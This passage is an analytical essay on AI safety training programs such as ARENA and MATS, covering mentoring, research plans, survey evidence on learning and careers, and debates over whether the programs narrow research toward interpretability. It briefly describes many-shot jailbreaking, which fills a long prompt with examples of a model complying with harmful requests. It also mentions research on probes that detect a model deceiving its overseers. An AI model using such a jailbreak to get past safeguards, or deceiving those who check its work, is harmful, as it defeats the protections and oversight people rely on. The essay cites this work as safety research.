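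Mentors do all this in little time. The median fellow reported two hours a week of communication with their mentor, counting every form of contact. Even so, a few remarks about research direction can change a whole project. One fellow said a mentor's advice on direction made the work far more valuable than anything they would have done alone. Another, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, found the arrangement "great for intellectual freedom and exploration" but still wished the mentor were more involved.

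A fellow who wants to depart from her mentor's plan also has to consider her chances of admission to the extension, which depends partly on the mentor's endorsement. Rocket and colleagues observe that fellows can be reluctant to reveal problems to someone who will evaluate them. They may be just as reluctant to tell their mentor that the project is the wrong one.

Mentors do more than use fellows as extra help with their research. Helping new researchers and gaining experience as a mentor were among the benefits that mentors reported most often, and one mentor thought this experience had mattered more than the research output. Far fewer mentors than expected found that the winter program had advanced their own research agenda, which Rocket and colleagues attribute to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than ten weeks could deliver. The fellows may well still have learned their mentors'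 methods, because ten weeks can be enough to teach someone how to design an experiment, even without a result that advances the agenda.

### Research plans and weekly check-ins

Halfway through the winter 2023-24 program, every fellow had to hand in a research plan with three parts. Take a fellow who is training linear probes to detect when a model is lying:

- The threat model describes what could go wrong, for example that a capable model deceives the people who check its work. It is worth 20 points.
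- The theory of change explains how the research would help. Perhaps companies could run the probe while a model is in use and stop the model when the probe detects a lie. It is worth 40 points.
- The planned activities and outputs set out which models and data she will use, what she will produce and by when. They are worth the other 40.

Ten former fellows graded the plans, and the median total was 76 out of 100. To write the plan, a fellow has to explain why her work matters, which none of ARENA's coding exercises requires. By the halfway point, though, she has already spent five weeks on the project, and justifying it is easier than dropping it. An unfamiliar approach is also harder to break down into outputs with dates. In a good plan for one, the fellow would have to admit that nobody knows what will happen in the fourth week, and a strict grader might mark the plan down for that.

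MATS designed the research plan around the grant application of the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds individual researchers, and one of the fund's grantmakers came to explain how it decides. Fellows thus learned to present a project in the form a funder expects, a skill useful for any project. Of the 42 fellows who applied to the fund for money to continue, 30 succeeded. MATS also considered outside funding and the grades on the plans when choosing fellows for the extension.

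Between these milestones, research managers help fellows make progress. Their role grew out of a trial with Perez's fellows in autumn 2023. Each week, a MATS staff member asked every fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing they needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said the summaries gave him almost all the value of his own check-ins. MATS extended the system to the next cohort, in which the median fellow estimated it had helped them get 10% more done.

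All four questions take the project as given, so they are better for finding practical problems, such as a three-day wait for a graphics card, than for finding out that the project isn't worth doing. Some managers went further. One fellow said that a manager had encouraged them to think about the larger motivation for their research, and another was grateful for "a space to question what I was working on". Whether a fellow was challenged in this way seems to have depended on the manager, and 40% of the mentors who had a manager suggested that their manager could use more research experience.

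### Written guides and shared code

Mentors also write down their advice, which reaches people they never supervise. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Perez lists the qualities he looks for in a collaborator and gives each a rough weight, with 70% on "getting ideas to work quickly". He limits the list to his own highly experimental research on language models and offers his tips only as a reasonable default, since people can succeed in different ways.

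John Hughes, a MATS fellow in summer 2023 who went on to work with Perez, then wrote most of a more practical guide for new researchers, including those about to start at MATS. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, by Hughes and Perez, divides research into two modes. In "de-risk mode", a researcher writes quick, untidy code to test whether an idea has promise. If it does, she switches to "extended project mode", with tests, code review and a structure that others can build on. Perez spends about three quarters of his time in de-risk mode. He used a notebook with about 50 lines of code to try out many-shot jailbreaking, which gets past a model's safeguards by filling a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

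Hughes and Perez also recommend particular tools, from code editors to UK AISI's Inspect, along with habits such as posting a daily update for the team. They released the guide with two collections of code used by Perez's fellows, one of shared tools and one of examples showing how to use them. A newcomer can copy this setup in a day or two instead of spending weeks building one.

Nanda passed the guide on to his own fellows, but noted in a comment under Hughes and Perez's post that not all of it applies to interpretability, where experiments often take minutes or even seconds and almost an entire project can stay in de-risk mode. He has also published his own advice, based on supervising more than 20 papers. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he divides research into exploring a problem, understanding it and distilling the result for readers. He says that questions such as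 when to persist or change direction are far from settled.

This is sound advice for the work these mentors do, and many-shot jailbreaking is a good example of a quick experiment producing a nontrivial result. But like ARENA's exercises, the advice favors questions that a small experiment can answer over work such as mathematical proofs, which can't be tried out first in 50 lines of code.

Tools also seem easier to pass on than judgment. MATS asked fellows from the winter 2023-24 cohort who had stayed on for the extension what had helped them technically. Those working on interpretability usually named TransformerLens and similar tools, the tutorials for them, and Nanda's training period. The fellows struggled more with research methodology and the details of machine learning than with basic programming, and often had to work things out by trial and error. Only 16 to 18 people answered each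 survey, but some participants in ARENA's evaluations week had a similar complaint.

### Strategy discussions

MATS has also tried to teach fellows about research outside their own streams, with less success. Before winter 2023-24, incoming fellows took Alignment 201, a remote course from AI Safety Fundamentals. Its designers had to allow for students with little time, varied backgrounds and limited help from facilitators. MATS thought it could do better for people who were all in one place, and replaced the course with seven weekly discussions of its own. The discussions covered questions such as how hard alignment is, how to prioritize among kinds of safety research, and what a good future with AI would look like. MATS enrolled fellows unless they opted out.

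The median fellow went to four of the seven discussions. Rocket and colleagues found that 51% of fellows would have preferred fewer discussions and another 5.7% many fewer. With the reading, a session could take half a day, and one fellow found this time much harder to spare as project deadlines approached. Another thought the discussions were too basic for people who already read about AI safety online, and many wanted better facilitators. These complaints are mostly about timing and quality, so the survey does not show that fellows were uninterested in the questions. It does show that discussions give way when they compete with project work, since weak results may lose a fellow her extension and skipping a discussion has no measurable consequence for her.

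Fellows did report broader knowledge by the end of the program. On a ten-point scale, they rated their understanding of the main alignment organizations' agendas 1.9 points higher than at the start, compared with a 1.5-point gain for their technical skills. The discussions can account for only part of this, since the program also had 12 seminars with guest speakers, and fellows shared an office and often a house with people from other streams. Two fellows said that informal conversations would have covered some of the same material anyway. Working on another organization's agenda also takes much more than being able to describe it.

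MATS planned to improve the readings, hold more of the sessions early in the program and make them opt-in. Making them opt-in spares fellows who would gain little, but it is most likely to attract those who already wonder whether they are working on the right problem, rather than those who have never doubted their mentor's approach.

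## The case that shared methods make newcomers competent sooner

The case for teaching standard methods depends on newcomers learning to do research sooner with proven tools and problems than by devising their own. The methods don't have to be the best that alignment research will ever have. Nanda makes this case at length in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). He advises readers to spend at most a month on the basics, partly with ARENA's exercises, and to learn the rest by doing research. He suggests starting with two to four weeks of throwaway projects that last one to five days each, then moving to longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, he recommends dropping the project unless it looks truly promising.

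### Why start with standard methods

Nanda advises learning the skills with the fastest feedback first, and his schedule follows from that. A student who patches GPT-2 small on the sentence about Anna and Tom finds out within minutes whether her code works, because she knows what the plot should look like. When she chooses a research question, she may wait months to find out whether it was a good one. She can therefore practice patching hundreds of times before she has practiced choosing a question twice.

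Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, comes late in this order. Until they have it, newcomers should "find a way to cheat", for example by taking a problem from a mentor or slightly extending a published paper. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they can recognize a bad one. He doesn't mind them pursuing one or two such ideas and being wrong, since they learn from it, but that would be a risky use of a ten-week fellowship.

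Shared tools also make it easier to compare results and find errors. If two researchers use the same library, prompts and measure but get different numbers, one of them has probably made a mistake, which they can look for together. If they each wrote their own code and chose their own measure, the difference may come only from those choices. TransformerLens now loads more than 9,000 open models, so a researcher can check whether a result from GPT-2 small holds in a newer one. Readers expect some of this checking. Nanda writes that nobody will believe a researcher who doesn't know the field's standard methods of proof and "key baselines everyone will ask about".

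Defenders of the courses also argue that someone who can train a network, find a bug in it and keep track of fifty experiments can use those engineering skills on a problem that no standard method covers. This is plausible, but results from MATS's coding test offer little support for it. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings of their fellows for three cohorts, with about 200 fellows in total. The correlations were -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02, none clearly different from zero.

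These figures don't refute the argument either. MATS had ratings only for people it had admitted, and an applicant who got in despite a low coding score probably had some other strength, such as a good paper. That would hide a real benefit of coding skill. Mentors' ratings also don't distinguish well between different qualities. Mentors score fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of the subject, but MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in these scores. At most, the figures suggest that, above the level MATS requires, more skill at ordinary coding doesn't raise mentors' ratings much.

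The argument from mentors' time is easier to support. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week can't spend that hour explaining PyTorch. One MATS stream applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to how neural networks learn. MATS says that applicants for the stream's experimental work need machine learning engineering "at least at the level of a program like ARENA", but only a shallow familiarity with the theory. The mentors want standard engineering skills even for this unusual research, and they are willing to teach the theory themselves. One alumnus who attended MATS in 2023 told MATS that it would have been better to learn more machine learning at ARENA first and attend in 2024.

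Other fields have a similar shortage of teachers. Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, defends the two-day coding workshops that the nonprofit Carpentries run for scientists. She grants that people learn more when the same hours are spread over several weeks. But where few people can teach a subject, the alternative to a short course is often no course. Kuhn thought that narrow training could help a whole science advance, as well as help the student.

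Becoming "competent sooner" can mean at least three things: learning skills faster, getting a job earlier, or doing better research than one otherwise would have by then. One doesn't guarantee the others. A fellow might get a job because of her mentor's reputation without having learned much, and an excellent student might find that nobody is hiring.

### Learning faster

ARENA's evidence comes mainly from surveys. Shortly before ARENA 8.0 began and again on its last day, all 26 participants rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The 29 people in the previous round, ARENA 7.0, did the same. The last column gives the average time ARENA 8.0 participants thought they would have needed to learn each week's material equally well on their own.

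| Subject | ARENA 7.0, before and after | ARENA 8.0, before and after | Estimated self-study, ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

ARENA gives the final interpretability score for the eighth round as both 6.4 and 6.3, a negligible difference. Participants' confidence in particular tasks often rose more than their general ratings. Their confidence in building a PPO agent, for example, rose from 2.9 to 7.6.

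The ratings surely reflect some real learning, since participants studied full-time for five weeks. But ARENA has no comparison group, so nobody knows how much participants would have improved without it. They had all set aside five weeks to learn this material, and many would have spent at least part of that time studying it anyway. One MATS alumnus, a former machine learning engineer, thought that staying in their old job would have improved their engineering more than MATS did.

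Participants may also use the rating scale differently as they learn. A beginner may give herself a 4 because she doesn't know how much there is to learn, then realize five weeks later that she had been a 2, so her recorded gain is too small. ARENA asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In the eighth round, most thought their ratings had been about right, a sizable minority thought they had been too low, and two thought they had been too high. In the seventh round, roughly equal numbers gave each answer. The errors went in both directions, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

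The evaluations week is a good reason to be cautious about participants' self-ratings. They finished ARENA 8.0 more confident in evaluations than in interpretability or reinforcement learning, even though that week gave them the least feedback on the quality of their work. Evaluations may be easier to learn, which would fit the low self-study estimate of 1.3 weeks. But participants may also have overrated themselves because they rarely found out when they were wrong, and the survey results fit both explanations.

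Research on other courses shows that self-ratings can err either way. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* reports an experiment in which physics students were randomly assigned to active classes or to lectures by highly rated instructors. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. ARENA's days consist mostly of active work, so its participants may well underrate what they learned.

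*Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) is evidence against the idea that short courses make newcomers competent sooner. The researchers followed 294 doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 American universities for two years. Of these, 48 had attended a boot camp of up to two weeks or a "bridge" program of four to eight weeks, which is about as long as ARENA. Two experts scored the students' research writing without knowing who had written it, and the researchers checked every publication. In 115 comparisons, they found no significant difference between students who had attended a program and those who hadn't, even in the skills that the programs most often taught. Students in earlier studies had been very satisfied with such programs, and Feldon and colleagues suggest that people confuse the intensity of a course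 with its effectiveness.

ARENA lacks a comparison like this, but this one has weaknesses too. Ignoring some complications in the design, groups of 48 and 246 are usually enough to detect a gain that would lift an average student to about the 67th percentile. They would miss a gain half as large about seven times in ten. Word adds that the 48 students came from programs with different aims. If only a dozen of them had taken a writing course, for example, even a large improvement in their writing could be too diluted to detect in the group's average. The other students were also going to learn much of the same material during their doctorates, so a head start might not have lasted two years. An ARENA participant who returns to a physics department will probably find no course on activation patching there, so ARENA can more easily have a lasting effect.

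ARENA's other figure is the total time participants thought they would have needed to learn the material alone. For ARENA 8.0, their weekly estimates add up to 9.6 weeks for material that the course taught in four, an estimated speedup of 2.4 times. The total for the seventh round was similar, at 9.4 weeks. Participants were guessing about something they had not tried. They were also comparing the course with studying ARENA's own free online material alone, so at best the ratio measures what the classroom, partners and teaching assistants add. It doesn't show how much the exercises help compared with another way into the field.

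Some participants doubted that speed was the main benefit. One told ARENA that the course was not that much faster than self-study, but had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted that they would have learned "even 10% of any of this" alone. The estimate of 9.6 weeks assumes that people would have finished on their own, so the saving of five or six weeks understates the benefit to anyone who would have given up.

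ARENA regards providing structure and motivation as one of its main contributions, probably rightly. But these don't depend on the methods taught. A full-time course on agent foundations, with the same partners, lunches and fixed timetable, might motivate its students just as well. These comments are therefore good evidence for running courses, but only weak evidence that the courses should teach standard methods.

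ARENA could test its effect on learning fairly easily. In its last two reported rounds, it selected 17 people who then couldn't come. It could give those people and the participants the same unfamiliar problem, such as finding a planted flaw in a small model, and have someone grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. A group of 17 is big enough to detect only a large difference, and those who couldn't come may differ from those who could. A lottery among applicants near the cutoff would give a fairer comparison. A second test six months later would show how much people remember. To find out whether the standard methods matter, ARENA would also need a group that spent the same weeks on something else.

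### Getting hired

MATS has more evidence about careers. When it recruited for the cohort that began in January 2026, it said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. Of the 72 alumni of the first four cohorts who answered a MATS survey in 2024, 78% were in alignment work, but only 49% were working or interning on alignment at an organization. The other 29% were doing research independently, some of them on short grants.

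The 72 respondents made up 46% of those alumni, and people who are doing well are more likely to answer a survey about their careers. The true share would have been about 36% if none of the alumni who didn't respond had been in alignment work, and about 90% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely. The later figure of 80% may be more reliable, because MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where every alumnus worked.

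Even a perfect count would not show what the alumni would have done without MATS. MATS says it looks for commitment to reducing AI risk and a record of relevant work, and people with both would often have found a job in the field anyway. This is a selection effect, a difference between trainees and others that existed before the training. For example, six participants in ARENA 8.0 had secured safety jobs before the course began. Another six were applying for specific jobs when it ended, and two of them credited ARENA or the office where it takes place for the opportunity.

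Alumni do give MATS much of the credit. In the 2024 survey, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first interview. When MATS asked how the program had helped with this, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could recognize. A survey in late 2025 drew 123 responses, and MATS counted which benefits the alumni named:

- **Research or technical skill:** 32
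- **A stronger résumé:** 30
- **Professional connections:** 24
- **A reference from the mentor:** 21
- **Individual support from MATS staff:** 13
- **Other:** 6

The analyst nevertheless concludes in the written summary that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni named skill less often. Skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, so the conclusion holds only if the résumé, connections and references are added together, which gives 75. Skill also overlaps with the other three, because a mentor who has watched a fellow do good work can write her a better reference. The survey shows that skill is only part of what MATS alumni think they gained, but it can't show how large a part. MATS treats these responses as an upper bound on its impact, since engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

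A good program can't create jobs that employers have no money for. MATS followed up with the 36 fellows who had stayed for an extension in 2024. Of the 18 who responded, about five months after it ended, three had no work. Most fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. In an earlier survey, many had worried about job advertisements that asked for three to five years of engineering experience, which neither ARENA nor a MATS fellowship can provide. The market has changed since then, and employers want more of the people MATS calls Iterators, who run experiments on existing research agendas. But when several trained applicants compete for one job, better training may change who gets it without adding a researcher to the field.

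MATS could measure its effect on careers by comparing its fellows with applicants who almost got in. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put roughly 63 more applicants on a waiting list. Mentors had ranked the people in both groups, so the two groups should be much more alike than fellows and ordinary applicants are. MATS could compare the two groups' careers in 2028, adjusting for their original rankings. Some people on the waiting list will have joined another fellowship by then, but a donor deciding whether to fund MATS would want to know what it adds over the next best option.

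### Doing better research

Nanda says that people who are completely new to interpretability can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining his stream. But this is one mentor's experience, and he picks his fellows from a large pool, partly by watching them do two weeks of research.

The 2024 survey covers alumni of many mentors. Since starting the program, 68% had published some alignment research, most commonly a post on the forum LessWrong. According to MATS, 10% said the program had sped up a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months, while 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. As at ARENA, people seem more inclined to credit the program with making the work happen than with speeding it up. But "possibly" is a weak word, and someone who would otherwise have written a different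 paper could honestly have chosen it.

Publishing more papers is not the same as doing better research, because a count of papers doesn't show whether the results are true or whether anyone has used them. Only 8% of alumni said that MATS had made their publication's quality "much higher", and authors are poor judges of this because they can't see the paper they would have written without the program.

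Comparing cohorts over time doesn't solve the problem, because the tools have improved too. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his fellows of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier, and he attributed much of the improvement to better language models to help with their work. A program that changed its teaching in the same period could easily credit the teaching with progress that came from the models. Mentors' ratings don't show such an improvement, since MATS found that the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts. Either fellows in general didn't improve as Nanda's did, or mentors came to expect more of them.

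Better evidence would have to come from the research itself. Experts could grade papers by fellows and by people from the waiting list without knowing who wrote which, much as Feldon and colleagues' experts graded students' writing. Other researchers could try to reproduce a sample of the results. Two or three years later, someone could check which papers had changed what other researchers or AI companies did, since that influence matters more for safety than the grade. Graders who learned from the same exercises as the fellows may prefer a tidy circuit analysis to an unfamiliar argument, so the panel would need some members who had never taken these courses.

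## The case that the programs reproduce a narrow set of methods

People who call the programs narrow can mean any of three things. Newcomers may learn narrow methods, so that most of them use the same few tools, such as activation patching or linear probes. They may learn a single view of how AI could go wrong and what would prevent it. Or they may enter a narrow social circle, in which nearly everyone is connected through the same funders, offices and friendships. Each can occur without the others. For example, researchers who have never met could use the same library to study different dangers, while close friends could disagree about both methods and risks. The remedies also differ, since adding a week of exercises on other methods would broaden what people learn without bringing in anyone from outside.

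### The pull of interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who was teaching AI safety classes himself, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that too many junior researchers were working on interpretability. He wrote that 14 of the 16 final projects in ARENA's June 2023 round were about it. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. He had also seen participants at ML for Good's bootcamps drawn to the subject, and he blamed himself for steering too many people toward it.

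Segerie was concerned because he thought interpretability did little for safety. For example, he could not see how the paper on indirect object identification, which explains why GPT-2 small prefers one name to another, would help anyone catch a model that was deceiving its overseers. He expected that if a company did discover deception in a model, it would do so by ordinary prompting. The count of 14 projects out of 16 is worrying only if he is at least partly right, since that concentration would be good if interpretability were by far the most promising area.

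McDougall, who ran that round and then joined Nanda's stream at MATS, replied under the post. He wrote that the capstone was meant to give people engineering skills and experience of working in a group, and that ARENA had not originally planned to push for safety projects at all. In the exit survey, some participants had become more favorable to mechanistic interpretability and some less, while their views of technical safety work in general had improved much more uniformly. He doubted that interpretability was drawing people away from other safety research, and said he had chosen it "instead of a finance career". But he conceded that the round arguably had "too much of a focus on mech interp", which ARENA might try to correct.

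This is a good answer to the charge that ARENA takes researchers from other areas of safety. It is a weaker answer to the charge that exposure narrows people's choices, because McDougall attributed the many interpretability projects to the time participants had spent around people doing interesting work in the field. The course also taught reinforcement learning that year, so the lessons alone can't explain why 14 of the 16 projects were in interpretability, and the people in the office probably mattered at least as much. O'Rourke and McDougall also listed "improving inside views", meaning a participant's own reasoned picture of the problem, among the round's three primary goals, so engineering wasn't its only purpose.

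A one-week project also doesn't determine anyone's career. The five full-time participants in ARENA's first round are too few to prove much either way, but McDougall's list of what they did next includes internships at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and funded research on getting models to reveal what they know, as well as interpretability work at the research group EleutherAI. Apart's hackathon figures suggest that much of interpretability's appeal does not depend on ARENA, since newcomers could sign up for a hackathon without taking the course. Segerie similarly describes starting with a background in mathematics and machine learning and wondering how to reuse it. ARENA probably strengthens a preference for interpretability that many technical people already have.

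Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later mentored at MATS, replied to Segerie that he strongly disagreed about the value of interpretability, which he considered the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. He argued that researchers often can't name the uses of a discovery in advance, and that Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. But like McDougall, who also defended the field, Ngo granted part of the complaint, agreeing that, on Segerie's numbers, people were "probably overweighting it". In a later review of his own post, Segerie said he had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but he stood by what he had said about the community's priorities.

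### Projects that show well

In late 2025 Ryan Kidd published *AI safety undervalues founders*, which argued that the field gives too little status to people who start organizations. Some commenters argued about what MATS rewards. Ngo wrote that he had walked around the latest cohort's poster showcase and that a large majority of the projects looked "shallow". He accepted that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months, but he objected that few of the projects seemed to be heading toward any.

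Ngo blamed incentives. A mentor may want a fellow to spend her time thinking carefully, but a "legible" project, one that outsiders can quickly understand and judge, will help her career most. He contrasted this with a three-month internship in 2017 with the researcher Owain Evans, in which he basically sat and thought about AI safety. The internship produced some blog posts but nothing an employer could easily assess. He believes it nudged him toward thinking more deeply afterwards, though he finds it hard to say how much credit it deserves.

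Competition for jobs can spread standard methods even if mentors, fellows and recruiters have no particular liking for them. Suppose two fellows apply for the same job after an eleven-week program, one with a graph showing that her probe detects lies in five models, and the other having discovered that her definition of deception fails, and why. The second may have learned more, but a recruiter with five minutes for each application will find the first easier to judge. Fellows can foresee this, and the surest way to have a graph after eleven weeks is to start from a method that already has working code. Competition has less effect on how fellows frame problems, because they can run a quick experiment about almost any danger.

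Ngo's evidence is one mentor's quick skim of a room of posters, which people design to be skimmed. The showcase also comes before the extension, which gives most fellows time to go deeper. But a fellow who wants the extension needs something to show by the showcase, so the pressure is strongest when she chooses her project.

The narrowing may begin even earlier, when prospective applicants look for mentors. One person who replied to Ngo had considered applying to MATS without a doctorate or coding skills, and said it was "incredibly difficult" to find mentors willing to make room for simply thinking about intelligence. To this person, most mentors seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses.

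A mentor can resist this. Ngo said that for his most recent cohort he had chosen fellows who would be happy to sit and think without feeling much pressure to produce anything. MATS lists a project from his summer 2025 stream in which Su Lee proposes mathematical foundations for a theory of intelligent agency, which is very different from quick empirical work such as activation patching. Ngo did not yet know how his experiment would turn out. He can protect fellows from the pressure for a few months, but they will still have to look for jobs afterwards.

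### What employers and mentors want

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, traced the problem to hiring. He wrote in the same discussion that anyone who treats MATS as a hiring pipeline will feel "huge amounts of pressure to produce line-worker talent". A large, fast-growing organization needs many people to run experiments and only a few to decide which ones are worth running, even if the field as a whole is shorter of people who can decide. The organizations that want machine learning researchers also have the most money and offer some of the most prestigious jobs, so they attract the most applicants.

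Kidd agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about a fellow's ability to do research, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. "I see this as a feature, not a bug," he wrote. He added that most of the technical mentors Habryka admired seemed to hold the same view, and to think that people could learn strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but he thought that good researchers don't necessarily know what matters most for the field, and that fellows can't learn it from mentors who don't know it.

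The disagreement depends on whether people learn to choose good research problems by doing research. If they do, a program loses little by selecting and training people for execution first, which is also the order Nanda recommends. Otherwise, the programs could produce hundreds of people who run experiments well but leave the choice of experiments to their employers. Neither Kidd nor Habryka had data on this, and following a few dozen alumni for five years would do more to settle the question than the argument did.

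Habryka also claimed that half of the fellows could not really explain, at the end of the program, why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this was incorrect. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts called the claim "sadly somewhat true", having met people in the eighth who seemed never to have thought much about the question. The same participant believed, however, that most fellows were very concerned.

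Kidd cited rising job placements, coding scores and mentor ratings as evidence that MATS was getting better at finding and training researchers. He also noted that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Habryka replied that he would expect the rate to fall if people were learning to compete for a valuable credential. He suspected that ratings had gone up because more mentors now wanted machine learning skill and little else. The ratings may not have risen at all, since MATS's later analysis of four cohorts found the average almost flat. More importantly, none of these measures shows whether a fellow can recognize an important problem.

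MATS's scoring formula for summer 2026 has the same gap, with no separate term for understanding the risks or for judgment about priorities. Individual streams could still ask about these later. The formula fits Kidd's description of what mentors want, and it is also the kind of result we would expect if Habryka's argument is right.

According to Kidd, the share of MATS fellows who are strong Connectors, the program's label for people who create new research agendas, seems to have fallen, though their number has generally grown with the program. He attributes the change that Habryka noticed to a shift from theoretical mentors and agendas to empirical ones. The smaller share does no harm if Connectors can still find mentors, funding and an audience, but it does if the growing majority sets the standard by which employers and funders judge everyone.

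Hiring can narrow how trainees frame problems as well as which methods they use, because they take on their employer's problems. A company that sells a model needs it to behave well this year, so it has fewer jobs for people who study how to control a system far more capable than its makers. Another person in the discussion said that an ordinary start-up can judge from the market whether it is doing well, while AI safety nonprofits get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and Bay Area prestige.

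A harsher critic wrote that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on "real problems" in technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy ones. Kidd answered that this referred to two mentors. He said that it was a tough decision, informed by a committee that included experts in the mentors' field and by feedback from past fellows, and that he had offered both mentors help with hiring. The critic confirmed that these were the cases in question and called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered. They objected mainly to most of the alignment field, but thought Kidd had a duty to set better priorities than the field does and should not use a committee to avoid that responsibility. That is a lot to ask of a training program, but if a program relies on established experts to choose mentors, an approach most experts reject will have trouble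 getting in, whether or not the experts are right.

### Learning from a mentor without deferring

Since at least 2023, when Kidd wrote *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS has taken seriously the danger that fellows might adopt their mentors' views without examining the assumptions behind them. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn a mentor's view of the problem in detail without accepting it on the mentor's authority. It encouraged them to treat their projects as their own, required a research plan, and invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another. Fellows usually shared an office with their stream, so MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups. Several fellows had changed mentors when their interests diverged.

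One reader of Kidd's post thought that newcomers should defer more to experts. The reader argued that beginners who learn mostly from other beginners tend to pick up naive views, and that if the field is making any progress, there must be people worth deferring to, at least at first. MATS replied that the field fills with overconfident novices who repeat basic mistakes if nobody absorbs the experts' models, and with "paradigm-locked, non-critical takes" if everybody absorbs them and defers. MATS tries to prevent the first problem by selecting fellows who are good at absorbing a mentor's model, and the second by having fellows question their assumptions and debate with their peers.

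Selection has a much stronger influence than debate. It applies to every fellow before she arrives, and her mentor's opinion of her later affects her chance of an extension. An opposing speaker can briefly unsettle a fellow, but she then returns to her mentor's project. Debate also takes time away from that project, and fellows had already skipped many of MATS's strategy discussions. By late 2025 Kidd was reporting that strategy workshops and reading groups had generally drawn less interest than the seminars.

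A fellow can disagree with her mentor about a great deal and still spend ten weeks on the mentor's question, because she applied to that stream. So deference probably narrows how fellows frame problems more than which methods they use. A fellow can help her mentor by bringing an unfamiliar tool to the mentor's question, but pursuing an unfamiliar question may mean asking to change streams.

Kidd has argued for accepting this narrowness temporarily. Someone who doesn't know what to work on can try a subject that "a decent number of apparent experts consider worthwhile", and so gain a deep understanding of one subfield and a shallow understanding of a dozen others that their peers are studying. He thinks this experience is common at MATS and good. Starting this way is reasonable, provided that people later use what they learned about the other subfields. MATS could check whether they do by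 comparing what its alumni work on two years later with their mentors' agendas.

### Neglect of older research

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, academics who study language, make a more specific complaint in *Mechanistic?* (2024). They describe two communities that study the inside of language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were publishing such analyses by 2016 and have held a popular workshop on them since 2018. The mechanistic interpretability community moved from image models to language models around 2021, and many of its members came from outside NLP. Until mid-2023, its members shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, so many NLP researchers did not know the work existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key way into interpretability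 for people from outside machine learning.

Newcomers can miss, for example, the early history of activation patching, though this hardly matters to a student who is using the technique on GPT-2 small. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda credited it to a paper from that year, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Missing the older criticism is more serious. NLP researchers who trained probes without proper baselines sometimes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a probe's success was weak evidence about the model. They then developed better controls. Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often cover the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward, and a student who relies on them could repeat the mistake.

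NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers use similar methods, including probes, attention patterns and experiments on single neurons. They differ more in their other tools, with NLP researchers more likely to draw on linguistics and automata theory, and mechanistic interpretability researchers on circuits. A narrow social circle has still done harm, because people who meet only one group waste effort rediscovering what the two share and miss the tools the other adds.

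Defenders of the newer community reply that its detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies by explaining how pairs of attention heads interact instead of describing heads one at a time. They also credit the newer community with making interpretability popular, and see the two communities drawing closer.

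The social media posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected mostly concern published papers or the community at large, although Transformer presents the academics' frustration as a reaction to an influx of eager trainees. In one post, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the 2018 workshop, complained that a paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. He named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and a prominent critic of mechanistic interpretability, as one of the researchers behind it. The habit of overlooking NLP research evidently doesn't come only from ARENA or MATS.

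Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and Transformer reports that he attributes it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Consistent with this, Saphra and Wiegreffe write that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the whole community, and that its promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 set off a flurry of follow-up papers. But researchers also follow up results because they are promising, so this pattern doesn't show how much of the interest is due to Anthropic's influence. Leading groups can also change their minds, as Google DeepMind did in late 2025 when it pulled back from some of its work in the area. If trainees follow a few organizations, a change like that would redirect many of them at once, and they might be just as concentrated in the next area.

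### One community

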